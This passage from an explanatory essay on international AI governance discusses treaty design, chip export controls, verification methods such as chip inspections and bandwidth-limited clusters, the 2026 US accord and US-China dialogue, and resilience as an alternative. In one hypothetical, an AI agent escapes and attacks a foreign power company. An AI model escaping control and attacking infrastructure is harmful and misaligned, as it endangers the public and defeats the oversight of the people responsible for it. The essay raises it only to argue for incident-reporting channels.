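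The argument for coordination depends on developers being able to move easily, which means a high *m*. But a high *m* also makes refusing to sign more profitable, so an agreement is harder to keep. If developers can hardly move, an agreement is easy to keep, but national rules would bind them too.

The argument also starts from the spread of capability to more states, and each state with a capable developer adds another government that must agree. Two governments form only one pair, but twenty form 190, any of which may be in a border dispute or a trade war. A shared inspectorate would spare each government from checking the other nineteen, but all twenty would still have to trust it. For open weights, one state that permits releases can be enough to defeat the other states' restrictions.

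Barnett makes a similar point about geopolitics. A regime to restrain AI could now plausibly rest on a deal between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. He says this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, each with its own demands, or if more states stopped aligning with either power. A war between the two powers would make talks close to impossible and give both a reason to speed up. He thinks such changes would be hard to reverse, but that pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to comply.

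Almost all the leading developers are still American or Chinese, so an agreement is more feasible today than it would be if many states became capable, as the argument predicts they will. By then, coordination may be more necessary, but it may also be too late to achieve it.

### Would the states that control chips be enough?

A much smaller group, made up of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, could deny new chips to almost any holdout, because so few companies can make them. TSMC alone makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Taiwan might not be able to sign a treaty as a state, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

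In the formula, denying chips raises *T*. It probably also lowers *m*, since a developer gains little by moving to a country where it can't train. A small country with lax rules and no chips would attract few frontier developers, so the chip-making states might not need it to join the agreement.

China is the exception, because it makes some of its own AI chips. Chip controls can slow Chinese developers but can't force them to run safety tests. The smallest group that could bind nearly every frontier developer is therefore a few chip-making states plus China. This group is much smaller than a global treaty would require, but it includes two governments that deeply distrust each other. Even this group couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded.

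*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that the United States might not need an international agreement. If strict chip controls preserved its lead and strong security prevented theft of its models, American law could control frontier development by itself, at least for a while. By late 2026 Chinese developers were only months behind and published the weights of many of their models, so American law alone could delay a dangerous capability but probably couldn't contain it.

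### Can governments check each other?

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may sincerely disagree about which is ahead.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately by sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras. Later, governments might verify a chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers at known places. That would require protecting the secret key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracted it could fake the response.

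Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One promising method is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips can still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but the groups can't exchange the volume of data a large training run needs. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work a data centre's operator reports, but both governments would have to trust the computers used to rerun it.

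Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research before they can be used. They think governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, if they have the political will. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite their mistrust. Military data centres, however, may be at least as sensitive as the nuclear sites were.

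International rules become harder to enforce as AI development spreads. If developers learn to train one model across many small sites, inspectors have to visit those sites too. If chips end up in fifty countries, inspectors need permission from fifty governments. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls help by keeping chips in fewer places, so that fewer governments need to take part.

The rules that are easiest to check are a poor match for what most governments want. A limit on training compute is crude, but compliance with it can be measured. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell requires judgement, and an international auditor would have to assess the national regulator's judgement. The auditor could confirm that Country A tests every model, but might not notice that its tests are too easy. A certification scheme or club could therefore have many members in good standing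 and still leave developers a choice between strict and lax regulators, as the EU's shared data protection law did.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

As of late 2026, no international agreement in force limited how developers train frontier models. Natorski, who covers events up to mid-2025, finds that states cooperate on AI mostly through soft law (declarations and principles without legal force) and that only a few take part steadily in the most important efforts. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does bind the states that ratify it, but it deals mainly with human rights and democracy, exempts national security, and lets each state choose how to apply it to private companies.

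President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit explains in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is also not international. It places no duty on foreign rivals such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it doesn't address the worry that they will undercut careful American firms.

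After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement committed the governments to talk and share information, but it set no rules for developers and created no inspections or penalties.

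A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. Barnett recommends exchanging information as a foundation for later checks. Rendall and colleagues believe that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would leave more room for a deal than American talk of a race implies. They want the United States to improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation, so that its improvements don't have to wait for Beijing.

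American policy has been mixed. Within weeks of the announcement, the United States tightened its controls on renting chips to Chinese companies and declined to join the other G7 members' statement on testing advanced models. Nobody has tried binding coordination on frontier AI, so there is far too little evidence to show whether it would work.

### What coordination costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists four drawbacks of coordination, and the three designs have these drawbacks to very different degrees.

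Coordination reduces sovereignty because a government gives up some freedom to change its own rules. The loss is extreme under the halt, where an American laboratory would need a Chinese inspector to sign off on a medium-sized training run. Certification reduces sovereignty less because each country keeps its own regulator and decides how to meet the standard.

Internationally coordinated rules leave less room to experiment. If California, the EU and China regulate AI differently, each can learn from the others' mistakes. A mistake in a common rule affects every jurisdiction that adopts it, and they may have to renegotiate the rule before any of them can fix it. Minimum standards limit this problem because jurisdictions can still try stricter rules.

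Negotiations take a long time. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of their organisation within six months of a summit, but the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of on-and-off talks. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model at the halt's ban threshold when talks began could be trained without permission a little over four years later, about halfway through a negotiation as long as START's. A treaty would have to let a technical body adjust the treaty's limits quickly, which would reduce national sovereignty further.

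Finally, a common rule may work badly in some places. A testing requirement designed for American companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could stop a university in Nairobi from adapting a model to Swahili. The halt avoids part of this problem by exempting small training runs.

Scher and colleagues add drawbacks specific to their treaty. The world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they weigh them against a chance of extinction that many experts put at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would find the treaty absurd, but might still support common safety tests.

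### Spending on defences instead

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude instead that if adversaries can match the best models within months, whatever governments agree, money and political effort should go to resilience: fixing vulnerable software, screening orders for dangerous biological material, and preparing institutions to recover from attacks. They argue that policies for keeping AI in few hands are fragile, because a single leak can defeat them, and that many overlapping defences are safer.

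Resilience also largely avoids the problem of holdouts, because repaired software is harder to attack with any model, wherever that model was trained. A government can start paying for repairs immediately, without having to inspect developers in other countries.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be too cheap to launch and too hard to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually prevail, attackers may succeed first. They expect AI could learn to break into essential computer systems before anyone has secured all of them.

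That reply is persuasive for hacking, but it supports a delay more than a permanent halt. Suppose defenders need 18 months to secure a country's hospitals, and hostile groups obtain a new hacking capability after six. The hospitals would be exposed for a year. An agreement that delayed the capability by another year would prevent this, as would securing the hospitals within six months. Governments could pursue both, and progress on either would make the other less urgent.

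The two sides disagree more deeply about harms nobody could recover from. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will produce at least one catastrophically dangerous technology too difficult to defend against. They give examples, such as advanced nanotechnology, but no evidence that would settle how likely this is. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain such power suddenly, so they expect time to adapt, but if they are wrong, better defences might not be enough.

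Some defences also need foreign cooperation. A country can require its DNA suppliers to refuse orders for parts of a dangerous virus, but a customer can order from a supplier in a country without that rule, and the resulting disease would spread to other countries.
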